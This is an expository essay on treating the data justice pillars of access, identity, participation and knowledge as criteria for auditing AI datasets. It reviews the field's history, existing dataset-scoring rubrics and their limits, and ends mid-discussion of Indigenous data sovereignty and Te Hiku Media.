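# Data justice as a framework for evaluating AI datasets: access, identity, participation and knowledge

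## Where the four criteria come from

Data justice is a field of research and activism concerned with fairness in how data make people visible and represent them, how institutions treat them as a result, and who controls and benefits from the data. It took its name in the mid-2010s, when scholars of media, development and politics began to argue that privacy law and data security failed to address much of the harm done when governments and companies record people's lives. In 2022 a team at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, described six priorities for the field, which it called pillars: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. The last four can also serve as criteria for judging the datasets behind AI systems.

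### Datasets and how people check them

Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build an app that turns speech into text, for example, developers gather thousands of hours of recorded speech, pair each clip with a written transcript, and adjust the model until its output comes close to the transcripts. Those clips and transcripts are the training data. To find out how well the app works, the developers run it on recordings not used in training and count the words it gets wrong. These recordings are the evaluation data. A benchmark is a public evaluation set that many developers test their models on so that they can compare scores.

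Training data and evaluation data can leave out the same people. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), the Turing team's main report, describes a facial recognition system that learns mostly from pictures of white men and so performs poorly for women with darker skin. If the developers never test the system on that group separately, they overlook both the group and the harm to its members. The speech app could have the same problem. If young city people recorded every clip in both sets, a low error rate would not show how well the app works for a seventy-year-old from a fishing village.

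Some evaluation datasets are designed to catch this kind of failure. *Introducing Casual Conversations v2*, a notice on data.org, describes a public, consent-based dataset for testing the fairness and robustness of AI models. Its makers reviewed the literature on demographic categories and consulted internal experts in fields such as civil rights. That is more care than many datasets get, though consulting internal experts is different from consulting the people in the recordings.

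Dataset documentation records why and how people made a dataset, what it contains, and how others may use it. For speech data, it can include who paid for the recordings, whether the speakers agreed to them, and what instructions the transcribers were given, none of which a listener can tell from the audio files. One common form is the datasheet, a set of standard questions that the makers answer. In a dataset audit, an auditor systematically checks a dataset and how it was made against stated criteria, and publishes the findings. An auditor of speech data might count the speakers by age and region, compare a sample of clips with their transcripts, read the consent forms, and call some of the speakers to ask what they thought they were agreeing to. Good documentation makes this work quicker, but an auditor who reads only the documentation hasn't checked the dataset itself.

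### Data justice before the pillars

Leslie and colleagues identify three separate ideas of data justice that appeared between 2014 and 2016. The earliest concerned open data, the practice of releasing datasets for anyone to reuse, which governments had adopted in the hope of increasing transparency and public participation. In 2014 Jeffrey Johnson responded by arguing for what he called information justice. As Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan (2026) summarise it in *Open data meets data justice*, Johnson denied that open government data represent or serve everyone. He argued that privileged groups are overrepresented, that the ability to analyse the data is uneven, and that data impose standards of behaviour that people then have to meet.

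A city's public log of requests for road repairs illustrates the first two points. The log records the streets whose residents know how to file a request, which may not be the streets with the worst holes, and a property firm with analysts will get more out of the file than the residents will. Of all the early work, Johnson's comes closest to a dataset audit, because it locates part of the injustice in the records themselves. *Data justice* (Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, 2022) describes how his later writing goes further, treating the way people collect and structure data as itself a form of coercion, so that a right to withdraw from a database must be considered as well as a right to appear in one.

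The second idea came from the study of international development. In 2016 *Data Justice For Development*, by the Manchester researchers Heeks and Renken, sorted existing views of data justice into three kinds. In a blog post on the paper, Heeks explains them and gives examples of injustice, such as governments hacking data on political opponents, or communities being unable to find out how officials spend development funds. Instrumental data justice means fair use of data. On this view, owning or handling data is neither just nor unjust in itself, and only the purpose counts. Procedural data justice means fair handling of data, especially with the consent of the people concerned. Distributive data justice means a fair distribution of data, which can also take the form of rights to privacy, access, control and representation.

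What an audit can find depends on which of these views the auditor holds. On the instrumental view, there is little to find in a dataset until someone uses it, and an auditor who objects to the speech recordings themselves is making a mistake. On the procedural and distributive views, the consent forms and the terms of access are already evidence. Heeks and Renken thought none of the three views was sufficient and argued for a structural account as the foundation, because social structure helps determine who ends up with data, and whom a data system benefits, before anyone has signed a form.

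The third idea came from research on resistance to surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass data collection by the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ. For *Towards data justice* (2016), Dencik, Hintz and Cable drew on interviews with British activists from large charities and small local groups whose causes were not specifically digital. They found that resistance to surveillance had centred on encryption and lobbying over privacy law, and had involved mostly experts. Other activists were ambivalent about this resistance. The paper introduced "data justice" as a way to connect surveillance with the social and economic causes those activists already cared about.

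The Data Justice Lab opened at Cardiff University on 17 March 2017 to carry on this work, and its first conference brought more than 200 people to Cardiff in May 2018. *Exploring Data Justice* (2019), which introduces a journal issue of papers from that conference, records a disagreement that continues today. Some think data are so bound up with present-day capitalism that "just data" is nearly a contradiction, and that making it a goal would only make unjust arrangements look respectable. They want data justice to be a form of critique. Others want it to be an ideal that can guide reforms in particular places. Anyone who audits a dataset for justice and recommends changes is taking the second view, knowingly or not.

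Linnet Taylor, of the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society in the Netherlands, brought the three ideas together. Her article *What is data justice* (2017), in *Big Data & Society*, gave the definition that later writers quote most: "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" through the digital data they produce. She proposed three pillars of her own under this definition.

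Visibility covers both access to representation through data and informational privacy. These can conflict, since a family missing from the welfare register wants to appear in the data and a dissident wants to disappear from it. Engagement with technology covers a share in the benefits of data and the freedom to choose which technologies to use. Non-discrimination covers protection from unfair treatment by data-driven systems. Taylor wanted to combine positive rights (to be counted, to benefit) with negative ones (to be left alone), and to challenge the growing assumption that being visible through one's data is part of the social contract.

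As Leslie and colleagues explain well, the early authors shared a complaint about approaches built on individual rights. These approaches focus on visible harm to an identifiable person and a remedy for that person, but data often affect groups. If a speech dataset leaves out an accent, an app trained on it works badly for everyone with that accent, even though no single speaker has lost anything they could point to in court.

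### From three pillars to six

The six pillars came out of a project for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that 14 countries and the European Union launched in 2020. The partnership's centre in Montréal commissioned the project, and the Turing Institute carried it out with an advisory board and 12 partner organisations in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. The team wanted to broaden a literature that, in its view, had stayed too Western, too academic and too focused on recent technology.

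According to the 2022 report, the six pillars came from a survey, a critical reading of the early literature, conversations with the partner organisations, and other desk research. The dates suggest that these sources did not contribute equally. The Alan Turing Institute's interim report, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (November 2021), already lists all six pillars under their final names. It describes them as provisional and based largely on desk research, and notes that the survey was still gathering input. The survey therefore cannot have produced the headings, though it may have changed what the team wrote under each one.

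The survey was also small, with 28 responses from 13 countries. The United Kingdom, Chile and Uganda were best represented, and 21 respondents held an advanced degree. The team hosted the survey on decidim, an online participation platform, and shared the link on social media and through its own networks. The 28 responses include replies from all 12 of the project's partner organisations. If each sent one, over two-fifths of the responses came from people already working on the project.

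The team showed 28 respondents Taylor's definition and asked whether it captured what they thought of as data justice. Sixteen agreed, ten agreed strongly, two were undecided and none disagreed. Respondents still found gaps in the definition, and the team went on to call it insufficient. Some respondents called it too broad, or complained that it left fairness and representation unexplained. Some wanted it to include colonial history. Others said that it treats people as objects of data collection without agency, and that it should cover access, understanding and consent.

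The team also asked respondents at the start for three words to describe data justice. They most often chose words like equity, fairness, access, inclusion and representation. Later the team showed them examples of data justice activism from around the world and asked again. Transparency, sovereignty, power, respect and agency came into the top ten, and access, inclusion and representation dropped out. The team doesn't make much of the change, which is what one would expect after showing people these examples. Of the six pillars, equity is among the favourite words in both rounds, access only in the first and power only in the second. Identity, participation and knowledge are not among the words the team reports from either round, although inclusion and agency are close in meaning, so the argument for these three criteria has to come from the literature.

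Leslie and colleagues give three main reasons for going beyond Taylor. First, they think visibility captures too little of how power works. Power shapes who gets counted, but it also operates through control of infrastructure, the writing of international standards, and ideas that lead people to accept their place. Second, Taylor treats engagement with technology mostly as the freedom to adopt a system, benefit from it or opt out. That leaves out designing the system together, or deciding democratically whether anyone should build it. Third, and most ambitiously, they want to begin with older injustices and ask how these get into data. They argue that starting from big data and its economics tends to mean accepting technology's direction as given and then looking for ways to make it fairer. Their historical examples include the records slaveholders in the American South kept to try to extract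 more labour, and the nineteenth-century racial statistics that fed into eugenics.

The second reason has the best support, since it matches what respondents themselves said about passivity. The first looks more like a difference of emphasis, given that Taylor's pillars already join privacy to representation and autonomy to benefit. The third marks the real break, and 28 replies could hardly settle it either way. In a sentence each, the six pillars that resulted are these:

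- Power means finding out who controls data and at what level, challenging that control where it does harm, and helping people to act together.
- Equity means asking, before anyone collects anything, whether the data should be collected or used at all, and rejecting statistics that show a group only through its disadvantages.
- Access means widening the circle of people who can use data, do research with them and benefit from them, starting from the material inequalities that shut people out.
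- Identity means questioning the categories into which data sort people, and resisting both reification (treating a contested category such as race or gender as a fixed natural fact) and erasure (making a group invisible by leaving it out or merging it with others).
- Participation means bringing affected communities into decisions about data from the earliest stage and on equal terms, with refusal as a legitimate way of taking part.
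- Knowledge means giving local and lived understanding a standing beside technical expertise, and expecting experts to examine the limits of their own standpoint.

The team holds that data justice depends on context. It meant the pillars as aids to reflection, not as a definition, so they are hard to turn into a checklist.

### Four of the six

The four criteria come from the six pillars, but the Turing team did not single out these four. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), the project's guide for developers, and *Introduction to the Six Pillars of Data Justice*, a chapter of an Alan Turing Institute online course, both keep all six together. No known publication applies exactly these four, as a set, to datasets. The four-part version therefore has no authoritative definition, and anyone who disputes what a criterion means has to go back to the pillar it comes from.

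Some recent work uses similar categories. For *Framing data inequality as an information justice lens*, Jia, Yan and Du (2026) interviewed 36 people in China: 12 who build algorithmic systems, 12 who use them at work and 12 who use them in daily life. Using a scheme from earlier research, they sorted the responses into inequalities of access, representation and control. Their access category matches the access criterion, and representation is close to identity. Control covers part of participation, since many interviewees described consent screens that left them no choice but to agree. They have no separate category for knowledge, though they report labelling bias that annotators cannot see in their own work. They studied people's experience of algorithmic systems and say the study offers no design principles. Santoro and colleagues have actual government datasets in mind, but they organise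 their framework around transparency and participation, which they call vision and voice.

The four criteria are practical choices because each relates to something a dataset has or a record its makers could have kept. In a speech dataset, access depends on who holds the recordings and the terms they set for others to use them. Questions of identity arise from the columns for accent, age or gender, because somebody chose the options in each. Evidence about participation comes from consent forms and minutes of meetings with the speakers' communities, or from the absence of both. Knowledge is relevant to the transcripts, which reflect judgements about the right way to write down what a person said. When a transcriber "corrects" a dialect form into the standard language, they put one kind of knowledge above another, and an auditor who speaks the dialect can find where this happened.

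Power and equity are harder to assess by examining a dataset. Power depends partly on who owns the computing infrastructure and who lobbies the regulator, which are facts outside the dataset. Equity, in the Turing team's sense, begins with whether a project should go ahead at all. Leslie and colleagues point out that a perfectly engineered system can make injustice worse in the hands of an oppressive regime. Examining a speech dataset wouldn't reveal that risk, because the recordings would be the same whether the buyer was a hearing-aid company or a secret police force.

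The division is rough, however. Equity also covers statistics that portray a group only through deprivation and dysfunction, which an auditor could see from a list of column headings. The Alan Turing Institute's interim report put dataset representativeness, probably the first thing most auditors would check, under equity. The four-part version has to cover representativeness under identity, as a matter of erasure. The team also devised its pillars to avoid starting from the data, which is where an audit starts. Critics of the four-part version have reason to want the two missing pillars restored.

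Within the access pillar, Leslie and colleagues set out four dimensions of data justice. Readers may mistake this "four-dimensional approach" for the four criteria. Distributive justice concerns how the benefits and harms of data use are shared out. Capabilities-centred justice concerns the material conditions people need to live well. Representational and recognitional justice concerns injuries to people's identity. Restorative and reparational justice, which the team added after the interim report, concerns past wrongs. Distributive justice overlaps with much of the access criterion, and representational and recognitional justice overlaps with the identity criterion. No dimension corresponds to participation or knowledge.

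## From guiding priority to audit criterion

The pillars are priorities for collecting and using data. An auditor has to settle several other questions before judging a dataset by any one pillar, and most disputes about whether anyone can audit for justice are about those questions.

### What a criterion consists of

A criterion needs a question, a unit, admissible evidence, a decision rule and a judge. The question must be one that a dataset could fail. The unit is what passes or fails, which may be a single item such as a clip, the whole dataset, its licence, or the institution that holds the data. Admissible evidence is whatever the auditor may rely on, and the criterion must specify how to treat missing records. The decision rule determines the verdict from the evidence. The judge applies the rule, and the choice of judge matters most where the rule leaves room for interpretation.

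One uncontroversial priority is that people should be able to reach whoever is responsible for a dataset. An auditor of the speech recordings might ask whether the makers have published a contact address that works. The evidence is the dataset's web page and a test message from an ordinary email account, judged by someone who doesn't work for the makers. The dataset as a whole passes if a person answers within fourteen days and fails if nobody does.

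Changing any of the five parts can change the verdict. If the unit is the clip and the makers collected their clips from forty radio stations, one working address is no longer enough, because a speaker may need to reach the station that recorded her. If the auditor may consult only the web page, a dead address passes. If the rule says "promptly" instead of "within fourteen days", two auditors can disagree about a reply that comes on day twenty. If the makers send the test message themselves, they will know to watch the inbox. The fourteen-day limit is arbitrary, as most thresholds are, but stating it lets people who disagree argue for another.

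### The table in the developers' guide

The Turing team came closest to this kind of detail in a table in *Data Justice in Practice*, its guide for developers. The team published the guide as a consultation draft in March 2022, took comments until May and issued a revised version in November. The table crosses the six pillars with three phases of an AI project: design, which runs from setting the agenda to obtaining the data; development, which covers preparing the data and building and testing the model; and deployment, which covers use, monitoring and retirement. Twelve of the eighteen cells concern access, identity, participation and knowledge. In condensed form, they give developers these instructions:

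| Pillar | Design | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Examine how material inequality could keep some people from the system's benefits | Let affected communities see the decisions about annotation, labels and categories | Share data responsibly and widen access to research |
| Identity | When collecting or buying data, watch for categories that misidentify, omit or erase people | Keep harmful categories and erasure out of data preparation | Check the system's categories against the changing ways people describe themselves |
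| Participation | Give affected communities a part in planning, defining the problem and assessing impacts | Involve them in design and development, so that the system fits their goals and has public consent | Include them in monitoring impacts and in arranging remedies for harm |
| Knowledge | Bring varied cultural views, practical knowledge, lived experience and disciplines into planning | Make sure the team has enough domain knowledge and understands local social norms | Consult people who have lived with the system's effects |

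These prompts mainly help an auditor see when relevant decisions are made. Identity, for example, comes up when developers obtain the data, when they prepare it and after release, so an auditor knows to look for three sets of decisions.

The cell on access during development comes nearest to a criterion, because an auditor can check whether the makers published their labelling decisions. But it doesn't specify whether a forty-page English document counts as open to speakers in a fishing village who read another language. Other cells are much less definite, with no threshold for "sufficient" domain knowledge and no way to tell when a set of views is diverse. None of the twelve cells specifies what kind of evidence to use or what to conclude when a record is missing. Most of the deployment column also concerns a running system, so an auditor of a dataset that fifty developers have downloaded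 could get fifty different answers.

It is at least clear who does the judging, because the guide is written for developers examining their own work. A long list of questions at the back expands on the pillars, mostly in the first person, with developers asking what "our" practices do. The team calls these questions reflective tools and warns that some may have no direct answer because the information may be hidden. That is reasonable for self-examination, but an auditor cannot reach a verdict on a question whose answer nobody can obtain.

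The guide also sets out general principles for AI projects, including data quality and data integrity, in stricter wording than the pillars. Under data quality, it describes a balanced and representative dataset as one whose make-up is similar to that of the overall population. Under data integrity, it requires an audit trail showing that nobody has deleted or lost any records. An auditor could test both. The team evidently knew how to write checkable standards, so the looser wording of the pillars looks deliberate.

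### Two ways of scoring datasets

Other researchers have written the evidence rules and thresholds that the guide lacks, though they did not start from data justice. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) takes its standards from data curation, the work that archivists and librarians do to keep data usable and trustworthy for later users. Its rubric has 19 elements in five groups: the dataset's scope; its ethics and its makers' reflection on their own position; collection, processing and annotation; data quality; and how easily others can find and reuse the data.

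For each element, the documentation passes or fails a minimum standard, and it can then meet a standard of excellence fully, partly or not at all. The unit of evaluation is the documentation, so raters judge what the makers wrote in the published paper, its appendix, the website and the code repository.

The team applied the rubric to 25 datasets, picked at random from those published between 2021 and 2023 in the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Several team members, with differing backgrounds in machine learning and curation, rated all of them. They used five datasets for training and rated the other twenty in three rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the rubric and its instructions after each round. They measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. For single datasets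 it ranged from 0.45 (conventionally only fair) to 0.89 (excellent). Disagreements fell from 32% of ratings in training to 25%, 23% and finally 7%. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this improvement came from a better rubric and how much from more practised raters. If it was mostly practice, new raters using the finished rubric should expect disagreement rates closer to the early ones.

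Anyone drafting criteria from the pillars can learn from the raters' disagreements. Three raters scored the same dataset none, partial and full on "reliability". To a curator, reliable data can stand for the facts they record, while a computer scientist tends to take "reliable" to mean that something will keep working. "Access" could cause the same confusion, since a data manager may take it to mean only that others can download the files. Raters also disagreed about how closely to examine a dataset. One passed a dataset for being readable by people and machines, and two others failed it, partly over whether a common spreadsheet format was enough. They were also unsure how much a maker is responsible for when the data come from someone else's earlier dataset. The team suggests that makers document their own steps fully and point to other people's documentation for the rest.

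One element, called context awareness, requires dataset makers to discuss how their own perspectives, their field and its history shaped the data. This is close to the knowledge pillar, so it sets a precedent for grading that pillar, at least in theory.

Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023), from Meta and the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, instead used numerical scores in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*. They surveyed more than 100 image datasets and gave 60 of them, 52 of faces and eight of chest X-rays, separate scores for fairness, privacy and regulatory compliance.

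The fairness score uses four characteristics: sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age. For each, the team multiplies two numbers. Inclusivity, r, is the share of a fixed list of subgroups that appears in the dataset. Diversity, v, is a measure of how evenly the images are spread over the subgroups that do appear:

v = −(1 / ln n) × Σ p ln p

Here n is the number of subgroups present and p is each one's share of the images, so v is 1 when all the shares are equal. The team adds up the four products and then adds a label score, l:

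F = Σ (r × v) + l

The label score is 1 if the people in the pictures described themselves, 0.67 if a classifier assigned the labels and 0.33 if a human annotator judged by appearance. For the X-rays, it is 1 if a medical professional supplied or checked the labels and 0 otherwise. The highest possible total is 5.

Suppose a face dataset holds 900 pictures of men and 100 of women, records no characteristic except sex, and was labelled by paid annotators. The fixed list for sex has three entries (male, female and other), so r is 2/3. The uneven split gives a v of 0.47. Their product is 0.31, and adding the label score of 0.33 gives the dataset 0.64 out of 5. With 500 pictures of each sex, it would get about 1.

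For privacy, a dataset starts with six points and loses one for each kind of revealing annotation it contains: names, sensitive attributes such as race, accessories, identifying objects such as credit cards, location, and medical conditions. For regulatory compliance, it gains one point each for institutional approval, the subjects' consent, and a way for people to have their data removed or corrected. The team looked for these in the dataset's paper, website and code repository, and counted anything unstated as absent.

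The datasets scored poorly, averaging 0.96 out of 5 for fairness, and 91% of them scored two or less. UTKFace, a set of faces collected from the web, had the highest fairness score, at 2.71. Regulatory compliance averaged 0.58 out of 3. The first version of Casual Conversations had the highest overall average, with all three regulatory points but only 1.56 for fairness. Meta made that dataset, and three of the paper's seven authors worked there. This connection matters less than it would for a rubric that depends on judgement, since anyone can redo the arithmetic.

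Averaging the scores can produce odd rankings, however. Caltech 10K Web Faces, an old web collection with no demographic labels, scores 0 for fairness, a perfect 6 for privacy and 0 for compliance. Its average is higher than that of LFWA, a well-known labelled set, partly because a dataset without labels cannot leak them. Mittal and colleagues call this conflict the fairness-privacy paradox and treat it as unsolved. The score also rewards equal shares for each group, whereas the Turing guide's definition of balance rewards shares that match the population. Where a minority makes up a tenth of the country, a dataset cannot satisfy both. Mittal and colleagues concede that unequal numbers may sometimes be better, for instance when a model needs more examples of one group to work equally well for it.

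A dataset that a community builds of its own members fares worst. If everyone in it belongs to the same one of the nine listed ethnic groups, inclusivity for ethnicity is 1/9, and the diversity formula as printed divides zero by zero. A set of faces that a village collected from its own residents for its own use would look unfair by these measures.

Both schemes also depend on what dataset makers choose to document, which varies with where they publish. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track with papers in data journals. Social concerns came up in 58% of the NeurIPS papers and 12% of the journal papers. Among language datasets, 72% of the NeurIPS papers described the context in which people were speaking, compared with 17% of the journal papers. These gaps probably result largely from what each venue asks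 authors to report, so scoring missing information as zero penalizes a dataset for its journal's reporting practices.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the effort of scoring. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) introduces DataRubrics, which covers ten aspects of data quality, including source, annotation methods, originality and reproducibility. The study scored 100 NeurIPS dataset papers by hand, then used language models to score papers from leading conferences on language, vision, speech and machine learning. Automatic scoring could in principle cover every submission to a conference, but it also moves the assessment further from the data, since the model reads only the dataset makers' description of what they did. None of these schemes bases its questions on the pillars.

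### The objection from context

The main objection to turning pillars into criteria starts from the view of Leslie and colleagues that data justice is "contextually determined". The argument goes like this:

1. What data justice requires depends on the context.
2. A criterion must hold across contexts.
3. The pillars spell out data justice, so they cannot be criteria.

The premise about context is true of requirements but not obviously of questions. The same team wrote one list of questions for developers everywhere, so it evidently thought they were worth asking in any country. For example, it is fair to ask in both Leeds and Lima whether speakers had a say in a speech dataset, even if this means a signed form in one place and a village meeting in the other.

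The premise about criteria is ambiguous. If it means that a criterion needs the same threshold everywhere, then numerical measures of fairness don't qualify either, although people still use them as criteria. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) explains that no algorithm can satisfy every desirable mathematical definition of fair decision-making, so somebody has to choose among them. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) leaves policymakers to make that choice according to the situation, arguing that no single notion of fairness fits every context.

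The premise may instead mean that the standard must be set before the auditor looks at the evidence. This seems right, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that audits typically assess compliance with "predefined standards, regulations, or ethical guidelines". But a local standard can also be set in advance, so this requirement doesn't call for a universal one.

The objection still has some force when auditors want to compare datasets. A statistical measure, once chosen, is calculated the same way everywhere, but "having a say" means different things in different places. Two datasets can therefore each pass a local test of participation without anyone being able to say which did better. This means auditors cannot use the pillars to produce a league table like the one by Mittal and colleagues.

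### Mathematics and licences

Leslie and colleagues warn that ideas of data equity are not abstractions to engineer into technology through "technical retooling or mathematisation". People who work this way, they argue, come to treat only the measurable patterns of bias as signs of inequity, and lose sight of forms of domination that do not appear in the distribution of the data. The warning appears under the access pillar, but it applies to any numerical criterion. The fairness score above, for example, goes up when a dataset has more of the listed groups in more even numbers, and it would go up just as much if the police had taken the photographs without asking.

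Developers can also improve a dataset's scores without improving anything else. *Fair by design* (2024) points out that they can game formal fairness measures by selecting people from particular groups until the figures look right on paper. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't account for duplicate images, so a developer could raise its scores without adding new people. In the example of 900 men and 100 women, storing nine copies of each woman's picture raises diversity from 0.47 to 1.

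A passed audit can also be treated as permission to go ahead with a project. The EU's AI Act can come close to making this formal, since providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment and sign a declaration before selling them. No such regime exists for justice in datasets, but a published pass could have a similar effect informally. Buyers could cite it, makers could advertise it, and anyone who still objected to the project would have to explain why the audit wasn't enough. Critics use the term "audit-washing" when an organisation deliberately arranges a weak audit to look accountable.

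Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible. Organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results externally. External auditors reduce the problem, but when an independent auditor examines only a narrow question, the dataset's maker can still present a pass as broader approval. A speech dataset's pass on contact details, for example, covers nothing else. This is the old fear that talk of "just data" makes unjust arrangements look respectable, and better measurement does not remove it.

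### Local criteria, process criteria and reasoned findings

One reply to the objection from context is to let affected people set the criteria locally. The community and the auditor agree beforehand on the question, the evidence and the threshold, which respects context and still gives the auditor a fixed standard. But it can be hard to decide who counts as local. In the guide, Jean Louis Fendji of AfroLeadership, one of the project's partner organisations, notes that a single African country may be home to more than 240 tribes and asks how a developer could involve so many. The guide also notes that people belong to several communities at once and that members of a community rarely all want the same thing. A speech dataset from fifty countries has no single locality. Someone other than the dataset's maker should choose the community, because the maker could pick an agreeable one.

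Another reply is to write criteria about process, which are easier to apply across different settings. An auditor can ask whether anyone consulted a village, whether they did so before or after the recording, and whether anything changed as a result, without knowing what justice requires there. The regulatory score of Mittal and colleagues takes this approach, but it awards a point for each step however well or badly the makers did it. A consent form that nobody could read counts the same as a careful conversation. A dataset can also lose a point for missing consent when no rule required it, as Mittal and colleagues acknowledge is the case for de-identified health records under US privacy rules. Process criteria are also the easiest to satisfy for show, so they work better as a minimum than as proof that people were treated fairly.

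The most promising reply is to replace scores with reasoned findings. The auditor writes down what the evidence shows, how it bears on the question and why it leads to the verdict. The argument in *Fair by design* points towards this approach, since it mainly concerns whether developers can justify treating a statistical measure as fairness, and a score alone gives no justification. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that raters using their rubric might write questions and recommendations instead of ratings, and treat disagreement as a starting point for discussion rather than an error to remove.

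Written findings of this kind can take account of context, and a dataset maker can't improve them by copying photographs. But without a threshold, they can be used to excuse anything, and the maker can quote the one favourable sentence in a critical report. Experience with the curation rubric suggests a compromise, since raters agreed more as they clarified their terms and examples. Audits can keep the question, the evidence and a short list of verdicts fixed, while using a local threshold and giving the reasons in full.

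The list of verdicts should include "cannot tell". In both scoring schemes, missing records usually count against the dataset, but records are sometimes missing for a good reason. Data protection law can forbid makers to store or disclose attributes such as race, as *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) notes, and outsiders then cannot check the figures. A "cannot tell" verdict distinguishes bad records from bad treatment, though a maker could use it to avoid a bad verdict by keeping no records. An auditor can guard against that by stating which record is missing, who should have kept it and whether the law prevented them from keeping or disclosing it.

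## Access: who can see, use and benefit from the data

Within the access pillar, Leslie and colleagues name four kinds of access:

- Access to data means that people can obtain records through responsible sharing, on terms that respect the communities the records came from.
- Access to research and innovation capacity means that people have the training, equipment and money to work with the records.
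- Access to the benefits of data work means that people receive a share of what others make from the records, such as treatments, tools or income.
- Access to capabilities to flourish means that people can live well, alone and together. A capability is something a person could really do or be if they chose to, such as getting an education.

Seeing, using and benefiting from data do not always go together. A schoolteacher in the fishing village may have the right to download the speech dataset but no computer that can process it. A university in the capital may have the computers and use them to build a dictation app that costs more than a fisherman earns in a week.

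An auditor can use the access pillar's four dimensions of justice to identify different complaints about the same dataset, such as a collection of dialect recordings. Under distributive justice, the complaint might be that the speakers were never paid. Under capabilities-centred justice, it might be that nobody in the speakers' village can use the recordings. Under representational and recognitional justice, it might be that the dataset's makers treat the speakers only as a source of data and credit only themselves. Under restorative justice, if schools once punished children for speaking the dialect, it might be that the project does nothing to repair that harm. It helps to record which complaint a finding supports, because paying the speakers would resolve the first but do little for the others.

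### Why open data is not enough

Leslie and colleagues generally support data sharing because it lets researchers check and reuse one another's work and improve the datasets. But they think "open data" needs limits, and their main example is medical research across borders. Researchers in a poorer country may spend years building a dataset and then share it openly. A better-equipped team in a rich country analyses it first and develops a treatment or vaccine that the poorer country cannot afford. The original researchers also lose out, because they lacked the training and machines to publish quickly from their own data.

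The team draws this general pattern from earlier studies, not from a particular dataset or vaccine. The dataset in the example would still pass any test of openness, because everyone has the same permission to use it. The gap is in the ability to analyse the data, as Johnson argued about open government data. Leslie and colleagues add that the same gap exists within rich countries, between large universities or technology firms and everyone else.

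Language data raise a similar problem. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, note that English is the first language of about 5% of people but made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Developers now want text and speech in many more languages. The organisations that build the models are mostly rich and powerful, and may employ few speakers of the languages they model. Smart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, argue that collecting this data can repeat colonial habits of extraction unless the communities take an active part. They also see benefits, including help with preserving endangered languages, and do not argue for leaving underrepresented languages out.

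### Questions an auditor can ask

Each kind of access can become a question that a dataset could fail:

| Kind of access | Question | Evidence | Grounds for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To data | Can the people in the data, and researchers near them, get the data on terms they can read and afford? | Licence, fees, a test download, replies to requests | They cannot, and the makers give no good reason |
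| To research capacity | Have people from the place the data came from done research with them? | Names and affiliations on papers, training posts, equipment budgets | They supplied data and had no other role |
| To benefits | What has come back to the people who supplied the data or worked on them? | Benefit-sharing clauses, payment records, accounts | The data earned money and none of it came back |
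| To capabilities | Can those people now do something they value that they could not do before? | Interviews, and the price and quality of tools in their language | The data led to useful tools, but only for others |

The first question needs a practical test as well as a reading of the licence. Suppose the speech dataset holds 2,000 hours of audio in a common research format (16,000 samples a second, two bytes each). That is about 230 gigabytes, which would take roughly two days to download over a steady ten-megabit connection. For someone who pays for mobile data by the gigabyte, the download would be expensive even though the licence is free. The makers could solve this cheaply by offering a small sample, a version for each dialect, or a hard drive at the local library.

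To assess research capacity, the auditor can list the papers that use the dataset and check who wrote them. A local name on a paper is weak evidence by itself, since lead researchers sometimes add a colleague out of courtesy. The auditor can learn more by finding out who chose the research question and whether local researchers had the data long enough before release to publish first. If a new dataset has no papers yet, the right verdict is "cannot tell".

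Benefit-sharing clauses are easy to find, but auditors can easily overrate them. A promise to return part of the income gives people nothing if there is no income, so the auditor needs the accounts as well as the contract. Capabilities are the hardest to judge, because whether people live well depends on many things besides a dataset. An auditor can reasonably ask whether the seventy-year-old in the village can now dictate a message to her granddaughter, but no dataset audit can determine whether the village is flourishing.

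Documentation matters to all four questions. Leslie and colleagues want those responsible for data systems to explain outcomes in plain language so that people can contest them. An auditor could give a few speakers the licence and datasheet in a language they read, then ask what a company may do with their recordings. If most of them answer incorrectly, the documents are not accessible, even though they are public.

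### Community control

The hardest cases are datasets that a community deliberately keeps closed. Outsiders have recorded, published and profited from the knowledge of many Indigenous peoples. Through the Indigenous data sovereignty movement, these peoples now claim the right to decide who uses data about them.

Its best-known standard is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They answer an earlier set called FAIR, which calls for scientific data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR is about how well data travel between researchers. CARE is about the people the data concern:

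- Collective benefit: data systems should be designed so that Indigenous peoples can gain from the data.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples should govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data should show how they support Indigenous self-determination, including by building up skills and respecting languages.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including future uses.

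The alliance meant the two sets to work together. In an audit, though, collective benefit and authority to control can conflict with an ordinary test of openness, as two licences written by language communities or their allies show.

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It began in 1990 as a radio station, gathered thousands of hours of audio, and later built speech recognition tools, partly to transcribe the archive. In its article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), the organisation describes itself as the guardian of the data, not its owner, and says that any benefit should return to the source of the data. It does not release Māori data openly, and it handles requests according to *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols.

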